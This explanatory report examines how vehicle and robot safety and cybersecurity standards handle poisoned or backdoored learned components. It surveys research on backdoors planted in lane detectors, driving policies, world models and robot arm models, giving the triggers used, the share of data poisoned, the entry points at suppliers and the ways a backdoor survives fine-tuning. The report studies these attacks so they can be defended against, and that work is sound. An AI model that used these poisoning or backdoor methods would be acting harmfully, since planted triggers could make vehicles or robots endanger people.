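# How vehicle and robot safety standards treat poisoned or backdoored learned components

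## What is a poisoned or backdoored component, and which rules apply to vehicles and robots?

Cars and robots increasingly contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. In cars, these components are usually found in driver assistance and automated driving, where a neural network detects lanes, signs and other road users in camera images. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025), written for the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, adds battery-health prediction and voice assistants. A robot may run on a policy, a learned component that turns observations such as camera images and joint positions into control actions. In each case the behaviour depends on the weights, the numbers inside the trained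 model, and engineers generally cannot tell from the weights what the model will do.

Anyone who can tamper with a learned component's training data or weights can tamper with its behaviour. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

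Two sets of rules are relevant, one on safety and one on cybersecurity. Most of the documents come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. A few are law, including the vehicle regulations that governments agree on under the United Nations.

### A lane-keeping network with a planted fault

In a hypothetical case, a supplier trains a lane-keeping network on 100,000 road images, each labelled with the correct steering angle. An attacker adds 500 images that show a yellow barrel with a black cross beside the road, all labelled "hard left". No other image contains such a barrel, so nothing in the data contradicts those labels. The network learns ordinary lane keeping, but it also learns to turn hard left when the barrel appears.

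The supplier now tests the network on 20,000 fresh images. Clean performance is how well a model does on inputs without the trigger. Suppose an honest network steers within tolerance on 98.0% of these images and the poisoned one on 97.9%. Nobody would stop a release over that. The attacker cares about a different number, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

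attack success rate = (triggered inputs with the attacker's outcome) / (all triggered inputs)

If the network swerves on 940 of 1,000 images with the barrel in view, the rate is 94%. The two figures come from separate sets of inputs, so a good result on the first does not limit how high the second can be.

More testing on ordinary images hardly helps. If the barrel appears by chance in a fraction *q* of ordinary images, the probability that *n* test images contain it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at one in a billion and a million test images, that is about 0.1%. The attacker chooses the pattern and so effectively chooses *q*. Even if the barrel did appear once, the single bad output would look like any other error.

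NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places this attack in a wider taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Poisoning need not involve a trigger. An attacker may want the model to perform badly everywhere, which ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting, or to fail on a few particular inputs. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights directly. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. On a public road, an attacker can control the inputs by placing an object such as a barrel at the roadside. Wooderson and colleagues report that researchers have already staged physical backdoor attacks on lane detection.

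A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker puts into a model in advance. An adversarial example, such as small stickers on a road sign that make an image-recognition system misread it, instead exploits a weakness in a model whose training the attacker did not tamper with.

The standards also differ in how they use the word "trigger". In ISO 21448, a safety standard, a *triggering condition* is a condition of a driving scenario, such as low sun on wet asphalt, that sets off a hazardous reaction of the system, whether or not anyone intended it. The public part of ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines a "trigger" as a criterion for triage, which means sorting which security information matters to a product. This definition has nothing to do with sensor inputs.

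### Where an attacker can enter

Making a learned component takes several steps, often at several companies, and each one gives an attacker a way in.

Data poisoning starts during data collection, when a vehicle maker records its own drives, buys footage or downloads public datasets. An attacker who contributes even a small part of this data can insert or alter samples without access to the training algorithm.

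Next, people or software, often at a contractor, label where the lane runs or the correct steering angle. Someone who bribes an annotator or breaks into the labelling tool can write false labels, as in the barrel example. NIST also describes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labels. In the lane-keeping case, the attacker might supply genuine footage of left-hand bends, all with the barrel in view. The annotators would label it correctly, but the network may still learn to associate the barrel with turning left. This attack is harder because the network can already predict those labels from the road markings alone.

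*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice of taking a pre-trained general-purpose model, known as a backbone, and fine-tuning it, or training it further on data for the task at hand. A backbone with a backdoor is a case of supply-chain compromise, meaning an attack placed in data, a model, a tool or a part before the manufacturer receives it. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the weights and so makes any earlier validation of the backbone obsolete. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the supplier's test report. It also cannot assume that fine-tuning will remove a planted behaviour, so it needs to test each time whether the behaviour survives.

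An attacker can target the code during training. NIST mentions the random number generator and third-party libraries, which are often open source, and warns about companies outsourcing training to a party with more computing power. An attack at this step can leave the dataset unaltered, in which case an auditor could check every image without finding it.

After training, engineers usually compress the network to fit the vehicle's computer, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits or removing weights that matter little. This produces a new set of weights, which whoever controls the compression tool can change. If the thorough tests ran on the full-size network, the version on the road has been tested less thoroughly.

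The maker then signs the file with a digital signature, which lets the vehicle's computer check, before it loads the weights, that they are the ones the maker released. This provides model integrity, the assurance that no one has altered the weights since a stated point. The signature doesn't show how the weights were trained, so if the backdoor was added before signing, every car accepts the backdoored weights as genuine. A thief with the signing key could also get cars to accept his own weights. Provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and who changed it, covers the earlier steps, but it is reliable only if the people who fill it in are honest.

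The last stage is updating. The maker gathers data from vehicles in use, retrains the network and sends out new weights, often over the air. Each update repeats the earlier steps, which gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the network. The attacker can also target the delivery channel.

No known proof can rule out all of these. NIST writes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs like those that exist for some cryptography, and that many defences are in use because they appear to work in practice. Nobody can currently guarantee that a component has no backdoor, so a rule can instead require control over the steps and evidence about the result.

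### Safety and security

In engineering, safety concerns harm that arises without an adversary. Security concerns harm that someone causes on purpose.

Road vehicle safety has two branches. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, caused for example by a failed sensor, a flipped memory bit or a programming mistake. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits of a system that is working as built, such as a camera system that fails to recognise an overturned lorry.

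The two disciplines also reason differently about likelihood. A safety engineer can often estimate how frequently a part fails or a rare scene occurs. An attacker chooses the time and place, so frequencies from ordinary driving are of little use for estimating the likelihood of an attack. Wooderson and colleagues describe the contest as uneven because the maker has limited time before it signs off a vehicle, while attackers have the vehicle's whole life to try and need to succeed only once.

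The barrel attack is both a safety and a cybersecurity problem, because the harm is a car leaving its lane and the cause is a person who planned it. No hardware has broken, and the software has no bug in the usual sense, since the network computes exactly what its weights define. The attack somewhat resembles a SOTIF problem, in which a system performs poorly in an unusual scene, except that someone designed the scene. ISO deliberately leaves such cases out of its SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), whose public scope statement excludes "cybersecurity threats".

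The public preview of ISO/SAE 21434 describes cybersecurity analysis as a search for what actors "with malicious intent" might do and what damage could follow. But vehicle security has traditionally meant guarding networks, keys and control units. A security team could protect the weights file from alteration while the safety team assumes the weights are sound, leaving nobody to check whether they were already poisoned or backdoored. To reduce the risk of such a split, the preview requires organisations to set up communication channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines, for example to exchange threat scenarios and hazard information with functional safety. That requirement alone does not settle how far these exchanges should cover training data.

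### What binds a manufacturer

Like a law, a UN regulation is binding in the countries that apply it. UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity works through type approval, an authority's decision that a vehicle type meets the rules and may be sold. Wooderson and colleagues name the EU, Japan and South Korea among the markets where it is part of this process. The regulation also requires makers to hold a certificate for their cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes they use to handle cyber risk. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues in connected and autonomous vehicles*, dates Regulation 155 and Regulation 156, which covers software updates, to 2021 and describes both as binding.

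A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO applies this to all its normative documents and adds that national law takes precedence. A car maker can make ISO/SAE 21434 binding on a supplier by writing it into the purchase contract. ISO describes that standard as not legally mandatory but increasingly a de facto requirement, because of regulatory pressure and industry expectations.

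ISO also publishes documents of lesser standing. A technical report only provides information. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document that meets an urgent market need. It can stand for at most six years, after which it becomes an International Standard or lapses. SOTIF was first issued as a PAS (ISO, 2019), which ISO withdrew on 30 June 2022 when the full standard replaced it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, has been a PAS since December 2024, so it can stand until the end of 2030 at the latest. ISO listed it for revision in February 2026. The vocabulary part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, has been listed for revision since July 2024, and ISO 21448 is also due for revision. Some conclusions drawn from the current texts may therefore change within a few years.

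Robots fall under different documents from vehicles. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and the EU's Machinery Regulation covers machines in general, including robots. The EU AI Act applies across product types. For cars, Wooderson and colleagues think future AI requirements could come through the existing type-approval process, or regulators might leave the industry to follow the general frameworks.

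The last column of the table shows only whether a document's stated subject includes poisoning. For the ISO vehicle documents, the entries are based on public scope statements and previews, so the full text may mention poisoning even where the entry is "no".

| Document | Date | Subject | Force | Is poisoning within the stated subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011; second edition 2018 | Functional safety of road vehicles | Voluntary | No: the subject is malfunction |
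| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | 2022 | Risk from limits of a vehicle system working as built | Voluntary | No: ISO excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of AI elements in road vehicles | Voluntary, provisional | Unclear: data and models are in, attackers go unmentioned |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles | Voluntary, often a de facto requirement | Yes, as one attack among others, not by name |
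| UN Regulation 155 | 2021 | Vehicle cybersecurity and the CSMS | Binding where applied | Yes, as a cyberattack, not by name |
| UN Regulation 156 | 2021 | Software updates | Binding where applied | Only where the attack comes through an update |
| ISO 10218 | Current edition 2025 | Safety of industrial robots | Voluntary | Not by name |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 2023; applies from January 2027 | Safety of machinery, including robots | Binding in the EU | In part: intentional corruption of safety-critical software and data |
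| EU AI Act | 2024 | AI systems, by level of risk | Binding in the EU; reaches cars mainly through type-approval law | Yes, by name, for high-risk systems |

The laws and UN regulations are free to read, but ISO sells most of its texts. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434 cost 227 Swiss francs each. The vocabulary part of ISO 26262 costs another 67, and the parts of that series that contain the requirements are sold separately.

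The price matters less to a car company than to an outside researcher, who mostly works from the free samples. The preview of ISO/SAE 21434 includes all the definitions but stops in clause 5 of 15, so it omits the methods for threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in clause 15. For ISO/PAS 8800, the free sample is the table of contents and the introduction. No clause title mentions security or attack, which suggests that the standard may not cover poisoning, but a clause called "Dataset safety analysis" could still contain a paragraph on it. For more detail, outsiders depend on papers by engineers who bought the text or helped to write it, and those papers mostly paraphrase because ISO forbids reproduction without permission. A claim that a standard ignores poisoning is therefore only as reliable as its source, which may be the full text, a preview or someone else's account.

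## What have poisoning and backdoor attacks achieved against driving and robot models?

Researchers have planted working backdoors in lane detectors, driving policies and robot arms, and most of the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The experiments assume very different attacker capabilities, from altering a few training images to fully controlling the training. They also measure success differently, so ranking them by their reported success rates would be misleading.

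### Poisoned road images

Wooderson and colleagues cite a physical attack on lane detection from *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* by Han, Yang and colleagues (2022). Han, Yang and colleagues assume an attacker at a firm that sells or labels driving data, who can add a small share of altered images but doesn't know which lane-detection algorithm the buyer will train. The trigger is two traffic cones close together near the edge of the neighbouring lane, one upright and one on its side. Cones are common on roads, but the team found none arranged like this in common traffic datasets. The labels on the poisoned images show the lane going the wrong way.

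The team poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) in TuSimple, a public set of motorway images. They then trained four kinds of lane detector and measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the one implied by the detected lanes. On clean images the poisoned detectors were off by 0.5 to 2.7 degrees on average, about the same as unpoisoned ones. With the cones in view they were off by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees. The unpoisoned detectors were off by at most 3.1 degrees on the same images, so the cones alone do not explain the error. A car heading 20 degrees off course would move a metre sideways for roughly every three metres it travelled.

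A second version of the attack leaves the labels correct and exploits the step in which software shrinks each image before training. At full size, the image looks like an ordinary bend, so an annotator who checks the original would find nothing wrong. The smaller copy that the network trains on contains the cones and a road that bends the other way. This version produced errors of 21 to 35 degrees.

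Han and colleagues also tried the poisoned detectors on two real vehicles, a small unmanned ground vehicle and a development car for Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one run the ground vehicle turned left at a right-hand bend and hit roadside trees. These runs show that the attack can carry over from images to a moving vehicle, but not how often. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, while its results tables give angles measured on sets of 50 test images.

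Later attacks made the trigger less conspicuous. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues used mud spots of any shape as triggers, on the road or the camera lens. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues, some of whom work for the car maker Changan, used an image-generation model to paint a small patch of mud or a cone into the training images so that it blends in with the road. The attacker in the 2025 paper is stronger than the one in the 2022 experiment, with access to the whole training set, knowledge of which detector the victim will use and the ability to poison 10% of the images.

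On CULane, a set of 88,000 mostly urban training images, the lane detector LaneATT scored 74.2% on clean images after poisoning and 75.0% without it. With mud in view, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, averaged over three goals, which were to make the lanes vanish, shift them sideways and rotate them. This rate counts lanes or points along lanes, not images in which the detector was completely fooled.

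The attack was weaker outside the CULane dataset. The team put cones on four closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. The sideways shift worked 57% of the time, compared with 74% with mud on CULane. Poisoning also lowered the score of another detector, ADNet, from 85.5% to 82.4% on clean images. Someone with a clean copy of the model could notice that drop, but a buyer who receives only the poisoned one has nothing to compare it with.

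### Poisoned driving behaviour

A car may have other sensors or software that catch a lane-detection error, but there are fewer chances to catch an error when the attack targets the component that decides how to drive.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, meaning the policies learn from a fixed log of past driving with a reward attached to each step. The attacker is again an outside labelling firm, which can alter the recorded driving and the rewards but has no control over the training. The trigger is a manoeuvre by other cars, such as two cars passing at once, one on each side, so the scene contains no odd object for an inspector to find. The planted reaction is a sudden left turn or sudden braking.

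The team poisoned 10% of the data and tested the policies in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. When the manoeuvre occurred, the poisoned car failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of runs, depending on the manoeuvre and the map. Without the manoeuvre, neither the clean nor the poisoned car failed on easy maps. On the hardest maps, the clean car failed in 18% of runs and the poisoned ones in 21% to 33%, a difference a developer could attribute to an unlucky training run. The simulator gives the policy ready-made information about the surroundings instead of raw sensor data, so the result is limited evidence of how well the trigger would work with real cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors).

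The first version of this attack was imprecise, because the car also swerved when only one other car went past. In such near-trigger scenes, the car failed in 78% to 100% of runs. The team then added harmless near-trigger samples to the training data, equal in number to the poisoned samples, and the failures fell to roughly a tenth on the harder maps. An attacker with enough access can therefore make a trigger quite exact, so a tester who tries something similar may see normal driving.

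A poisoned component can also mislead a clean one. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a video world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving scene. A separate module plans the car's path from that prediction. The attacker poisons 5% of the video sequences used to fine-tune the world model, adding an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames of each and leaving the next four unaltered. The world model learns from these sequences that such riders disappear.

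The team tested this on nuScenes, a public set of recorded street scenes, by inserting the rider into all four opening frames. The world model dropped the rider from its prediction in 92.5% of cases. In 86.2% of cases, it dropped the rider and the planning module also carried on where it should have slowed or stopped. Image quality and path accuracy on ordinary scenes stayed close to those of a clean model. The planning module had trained only on clean data, so auditing that data would not have explained its behaviour. The experiment did not involve driving a car or test how a complete vehicle with other sensors would react.

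The rider is both the trigger and the person the car would hit. Where such riders are common, the attacker does not need to be near the car, but ordinary testing is more likely to expose the fault. The same is true of a scenario in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), where a third party supplies a car with a model that turns camera images into written driving instructions. When a football appears in the street, the backdoored model instructs the car to accelerate.

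### Backdoored robot models

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker is an outside company that trains such a model for a customer. The company controls the training but cannot influence how the customer later uses the model.

The attacker first trains the image-processing part so that a picture with the trigger produces very different internal signals from the same picture without it. The rest of the model then trains only on clean data, so it never learns to respond to the unusual signals. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the poisoned model completed about 96% of tasks without a trigger, compared with about 97% for a clean model. With a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick in view, it completed 5% at most. The arm usually started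 out normally, then drifted off course over many steps.

Work on these models often uses a stricter attack success rate than the simple share of triggered inputs. It compares the poisoned model with a clean one, both with and without the trigger:

attack success rate = (1 − *P*₁/*C*₁) × (*P*₀/*C*₀), capped at 100%

Here *P* is the poisoned model's task success rate and *C* is the clean model's, with 1 marking trials with the trigger and 0 marking trials without it. The second factor lowers the score of an attack that damages normal performance. *BadVLA* scores between 96% and 98%, depending on the trigger. However, the score counts failed tasks without measuring how dangerous they are, and an arm that drifts off course beside a person may do harm where a failure to pick up a cup may not.

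A more dangerous attack would make the robot do something specific. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports that earlier backdoors mostly caused general failure or one fixed action, such as opening the gripper. It adds an attack meant to produce a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) does this with only 1% of the training demonstrations poisoned, using an attack meant to leave the robot's normal performance intact. The trigger is a virtual object whose texture, size and position the attacker tunes against a copy of a robot model. In trials on a real robot, the arm followed the attacker's path.

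This result suggests that an attacker may now need only a small share of bad demonstrations and a carefully designed trigger. In 2025, an attacker apparently needed control of the training. In the tests for *BadVLA*, plain data poisoning made the model fail every task, with or without the trigger.

Triggers have also become harder to recognise. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses ordinary states of the workplace as triggers, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, in simulation and on a Franka robot arm. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the arm's starting position, so checking the camera images for an odd object would not reveal it.

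### Backdoors that survive the buyer's fine-tuning

A buyer who fine-tunes a pre-trained robot model could, in principle, overwrite a backdoor planted in it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attacker who controls the model before release but has no access to the buyer's data or training afterwards.

The team first measured which parts of a model change when a buyer fine-tunes it. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements. The team then planted a backdoor only in the stable parts, with everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers, and fine-tuned the model on clean data as a buyer would. The attack success rate on the LIBERO benchmark was still 95.3%. It was 42.2% when the backdoor was spread over the whole model and 10.8% when it was planted in the parts that change most.

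On a real Franka arm, the attack success rate averaged 79.8%. But even without the trigger, the clean model completed only 29.3% of tasks and the poisoned one 28.3%. When the task was to pick up an object and put it in a box, both models succeeded 18% of the time without the trigger, and the poisoned model succeeded 2% of the time with it. The attack success rate for that task is calculated as (1 − 2/18) × (18/18), or 88.9%, although the drop was only 16 percentage points. The experiment shows that the backdoor works on physical hardware, but a test on a more capable robot would give a clearer idea of the harm.

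*BadVLA* and Zhou and colleagues report different results for how well the *BadVLA* attack works after fine-tuning. In *BadVLA*'s 2025 tests, average attack success rates stayed above 90% after a poisoned model was fine-tuned on new LIBERO tasks. Zhou and colleagues put the same attack into a model trained on a larger set of LIBERO tasks, fine-tuned it on others and measured a success rate of 31.7%. The different set-ups may explain part of the gap.

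In lane detection, the effect of clean fine-tuning was modest: it cut the sideways-shift attack of Liao and colleagues from 74% to 64%.

The table gives the main figures. The share of poisoned data does not meaningfully limit an attacker who controls the training.

| Work | Attacker's access | Data poisoned | Trigger | Performance without trigger | Effect with trigger | Where shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
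| Han and colleagues | Data or labelling supplier | 0.6–2.8% of images | Two cones | Heading error 0.5–2.7°, about the same as clean | Heading error 18.5–25.7° | Recorded images, two vehicles |
| Liao and colleagues | Training data; knows the model | 10% of images | Mud or cone | Accuracy 75.0% clean, 74.2% poisoned (LaneATT) | 76% success | Recorded images; 57% on closed-road photographs |
| Chen and colleagues | Labelling supplier | 10% of driving data | Other cars' manoeuvre | Failure on hard maps 18% clean, 21–33% poisoned | Failure in 56–100% of runs | Simulation |
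| Shuai and colleagues | Contributor of fine-tuning data | 5% of sequences | Delivery rider | Close to clean | 86.2% success | Recorded scenes, rider inserted |
| *BadVLA* | Controls the training | Not a limit | Block, mug or stick | About 97% clean, 96% poisoned | 96–98% success | Simulation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Controls the model before release | Not a limit | Everyday object | Simulation 96.4% clean, 95.0% poisoned; arm 29.3% and 28.3% | 95.3% success in simulation, 79.8% on the arm | Simulation, Franka arm |

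### How much data an attacker needs to poison

Experiments on language models suggest that a larger dataset may not be safer, even though percentages like these imply that an attacker would have to corrupt more of it. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published the largest experiments of this kind up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models and datasets grew. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

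If the attacker needs the same number *N* of poisoned samples regardless of the number *C* of clean ones, the poisoned share needed is *N*/(*N* + *C*). The largest of these datasets is about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share needed would fall by about the same factor. A rule that tolerates a fixed percentage of bad data would then become weaker as the dataset grows.

There is some reason to expect this to carry over to driving and robot models, because clean data without the trigger does little to counteract a backdoor, in images as much as in text. The results of Han and colleagues fit this to some extent, since 20 poisoned images gave errors of 16 to 25 degrees and 100 gave 21 to 25. But they used a single dataset, so this shows only that the effect levelled off early, not what would happen with ten times as many clean images.

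There are also reasons for doubt. A cone or a mug used as a trigger looks different from every angle and in every light, whereas a written trigger can be the same string each time. A control policy also has to keep up the planted behaviour over many steps. Chen and colleagues found that triggers with more cars needed more poisoned data, so the amount needed depends on how complicated the attack is. The driving and robot experiments mostly report the poisoned share of a fixed dataset, which is not necessarily the minimum needed. Liao and colleagues poisoned 10% of CULane, about 8,800 images, but fewer might have worked.

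The attacker's access also differs. Anyone can publish a web page that ends up in a language model's training data. A car maker that records its own drives is harder to reach, although its labelling contractor might not be. Robot datasets may be small enough that the difference between a fixed number and a percentage of poisoned examples hardly matters, since 1% of 2,000 demonstrations is 20. The language-model result is a good reason not to rely on percentages, but it doesn't establish a safe limit on poisoned examples for a driving or robot policy.

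### Staged attacks and real incidents

Researchers staged all of these attacks on models they controlled, and none is a confirmed case of a poisoned production vehicle or robot. Wooderson and colleagues, writing for the car industry in August 2025, also illustrate poisoning with research experiments rather than an incident.

This is weak evidence that no such case exists. A planted backdoor may go unnoticed until someone uses it, and even then an investigator might record a crash as a lane-detection error. To identify it as an attack, the investigator would need the exact weights and some idea of the trigger, or evidence from the supplier. It is therefore hard to estimate the likelihood of an attack from past cases.

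These attacks may also not work on commercial products. The 2022 experiment on an Apollo development car came closest to a real product, and the others used recorded images, simulators or tabletop robot arms. A production car may check one sensor against another or hand control back to the driver, which could weaken an attack. The experiments mostly measure the learned component alone, so they show that a planted behaviour is possible but not how likely it is to cause a crash.

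### Attack properties that matter for a standard

- Normal clean performance. Several poisoned models lost about one percentage point or less on ordinary inputs, and a buyer without a clean copy may not notice a larger loss.
- A trigger that the attacker chooses and can make rare. It can be an object, another car's manoeuvre or the position of the robot's own arm, so no fixed list of suspicious objects will cover it. Some triggers, such as an open drawer, are common, and ordinary use could set them off by accident.
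- Entry at a supplier. The attacker may be a labelling firm, a company that trains models for others or the publisher of a pre-trained model. A manufacturer can secure its own network completely and still install the backdoor itself.
- Persistence through retraining. Fine-tuning weakened some backdoors a great deal and others hardly at all. Further training on clean data is therefore not a reliable remedy.
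- One model copied to a whole fleet. A worn sensor usually affects one car, but every car with the same weights has the same backdoor, and attackers could set it off in many places on the same day. A backup computer that runs a copy of the same model would fail in the same way.

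## Do ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) cover a deliberately planted trigger?

Neither standard fully covers a planted trigger. A backdoor fits ISO 26262's idea of a fault fairly well, but developers use that standard's methods to find unintentional mistakes. ISO 21448 deals with errors that appear only in particular scenes, as a backdoor's do, but its scope excludes cybersecurity threats. Some ordinary safety measures under both standards can still reduce the harm.

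The free previews contain the opening clauses of Parts 2 and 8 of ISO 26262 and the first three clauses of ISO 21448. Engineers who apply the two standards have described much of the rest.

### How developers rate hazards under ISO 26262

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Developers take a function such as lane keeping, list the ways it could malfunction and rate each dangerous situation on severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often vehicles are in that situation) and controllability (how easily a driver could prevent the harm). These ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with stricter requirements at higher levels. In the Part 3 rating table, only the worst rating on all three scales gives ASIL D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Situations rated below A need only ordinary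 quality management.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams but may ask the driver to take over. One of its examples is a simpler lane-keeping system. If that system steers the car out of its lane with extreme force, the driver cannot control the car even with both hands on the wheel, so this hazard calls for an ASIL D safety mechanism. A limiter on the steering force is enough, and it needs no complex perception software. The driver can probably correct a gentler drift, so that hazard usually gets only quality management and falls outside ISO 26262.

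The HARA rates the hazard regardless of its cause, so the limiter also works against a backdoor that its designers did not have in mind. If the poisoned network from the earlier example commands a hard left turn at the barrel, the limiter reduces it to a gentle one. But an attacker who knows the limit could plant a drift that stays within it and place the barrel on a narrow bridge or just before an oncoming lorry, where the driver has little time to react. The rating for gentle drifts assumes that nobody chooses where they happen.

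### Is a backdoor a systematic fault?

ISO 26262 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip or a flipped memory bit, occur at unpredictable times but at rates engineers can estimate. Systematic failures have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design or the process removes them. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Developers guard against them with reviews, tests and a disciplined process.

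Judged by its effects, a backdoor is a systematic fault, because it is present in every car with the same weights and only a change to the model removes it. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers faults that cause hazards by making the system deviate from it. A backdoored lane-keeping network that swerves at a barrel deviates from what its developers intended, which also supports classing the backdoor as a fault.

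The label does not help much in finding the backdoor, though. In conventional software, a reviewer can compare the code with the requirements and ask why a line about barrels is there, but a neural network has no such line. More broadly, Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify. Yet if a system must detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road, no current perception system can do this every time, and intensive testing will always reveal violations. Developers therefore have to accept some errors, which could easily include a triggered error found by chance.

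There is also a dispute over which standard applies. ISO 26262 "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, so a maker could argue that a network that steers badly in an unusual scene has a performance problem, which belongs under ISO 21448. ISO acknowledges that such weaknesses could be interpreted as systematic faults but prescribes separate measures for them. If the maker knew that someone had planted the weakness, the case would go to the security team. The choice of standard depends on the cause, which the engineers who first see the bad steering probably won't know.

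*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) presents a HARA and a security analysis side by side for the neural networks that interpret camera images. Poisoned training images appear only in the security analysis. The HARA does not exclude attacks altogether, since it includes misclassification caused by crafted inputs.

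### Suppliers, tools and the link to cybersecurity

Many of the ways to plant a backdoor involve suppliers, which Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers. It requires a customer to evaluate whether a supplier can develop parts of comparable complexity and ASIL. The suggested evidence includes a quality management system, past performance and earlier safety assessments. These criteria all concern competence, so a labelling firm with one bribed annotator could score well on every point.

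The supplier requirements extend to subcontractors at every level, which helps when a supplier subcontracts labelling. However, a note exempts purchases that place no responsibility for safety on the supplier, so a plain image-labelling contract might fall outside the clause. Off-the-shelf software can also be exempt if it passes a separate qualification for software components. A maker might try to qualify a downloaded backbone this way, but fine-tuning would make the qualification obsolete, as it does any earlier validation.

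Part 8 also has a clause on confidence in software tools, because a faulty tool can introduce an error into a sound design or fail to reveal one. Practitioners usually describe the method as asking whether a tool's malfunction could affect the product and how likely developers would be to notice. The answers set a tool confidence level, which determines whether the tool needs qualification. The headings in the preview list several ways to qualify a tool, including a record of successful use, an evaluation of how its makers developed it and direct validation.

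For a learned component, the tools would plausibly include the labelling software, the training program and the program that compresses the network. A record of successful use is weak evidence against tampering, because an attacker could alter a tool after years of good results. Validation is better, but comparing the network before and after compression on ordinary images would still miss a trigger. If the attacker poisoned only the data, every tool may work correctly.

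ISO lists references to cybersecurity among the changes in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. Part 2 now has an annex on how safety and cybersecurity work might interact, which describes points of contact from management and early design until after the start of production. Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a mailing-list post from HORIBA MIRA, explains that organisations must consider effective communication channels with related disciplines, such as cybersecurity, as part of their safety culture.

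But the annex is informative, and under ISO's compliance rules, informative content is only guidance. A company could therefore set up the channels and hold regular meetings between the two teams without ever discussing who labelled the training images. ISO also published this edition almost three years before ISO/SAE 21434, so the edition could not build on that standard's methods.

### What ISO 21448 covers and excludes

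ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous without having a fault in the ISO 26262 sense. Its examples of causes include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that copes badly with variations in sensor input, and ISO says these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. Pavlitska and colleagues write that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, but the preview of ISO 21448 shows that its introduction at least mentions machine learning and includes the weaknesses of AI-based algorithms in the standard's scope. ISO/PAS 8800 later extended both standards to AI in more detail.

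The central term is *functional insufficiency*, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance. It has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The poor classification is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition. The braking causes harm if another car is close behind and its driver cannot react in time.

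A backdoor has the same structure. The planted association corresponds to the insufficiency, the barrel to the triggering condition and the swerve to the hazardous behaviour. If the network had picked up the association by accident, from mislabelled photographs, ISO 21448 would apply.

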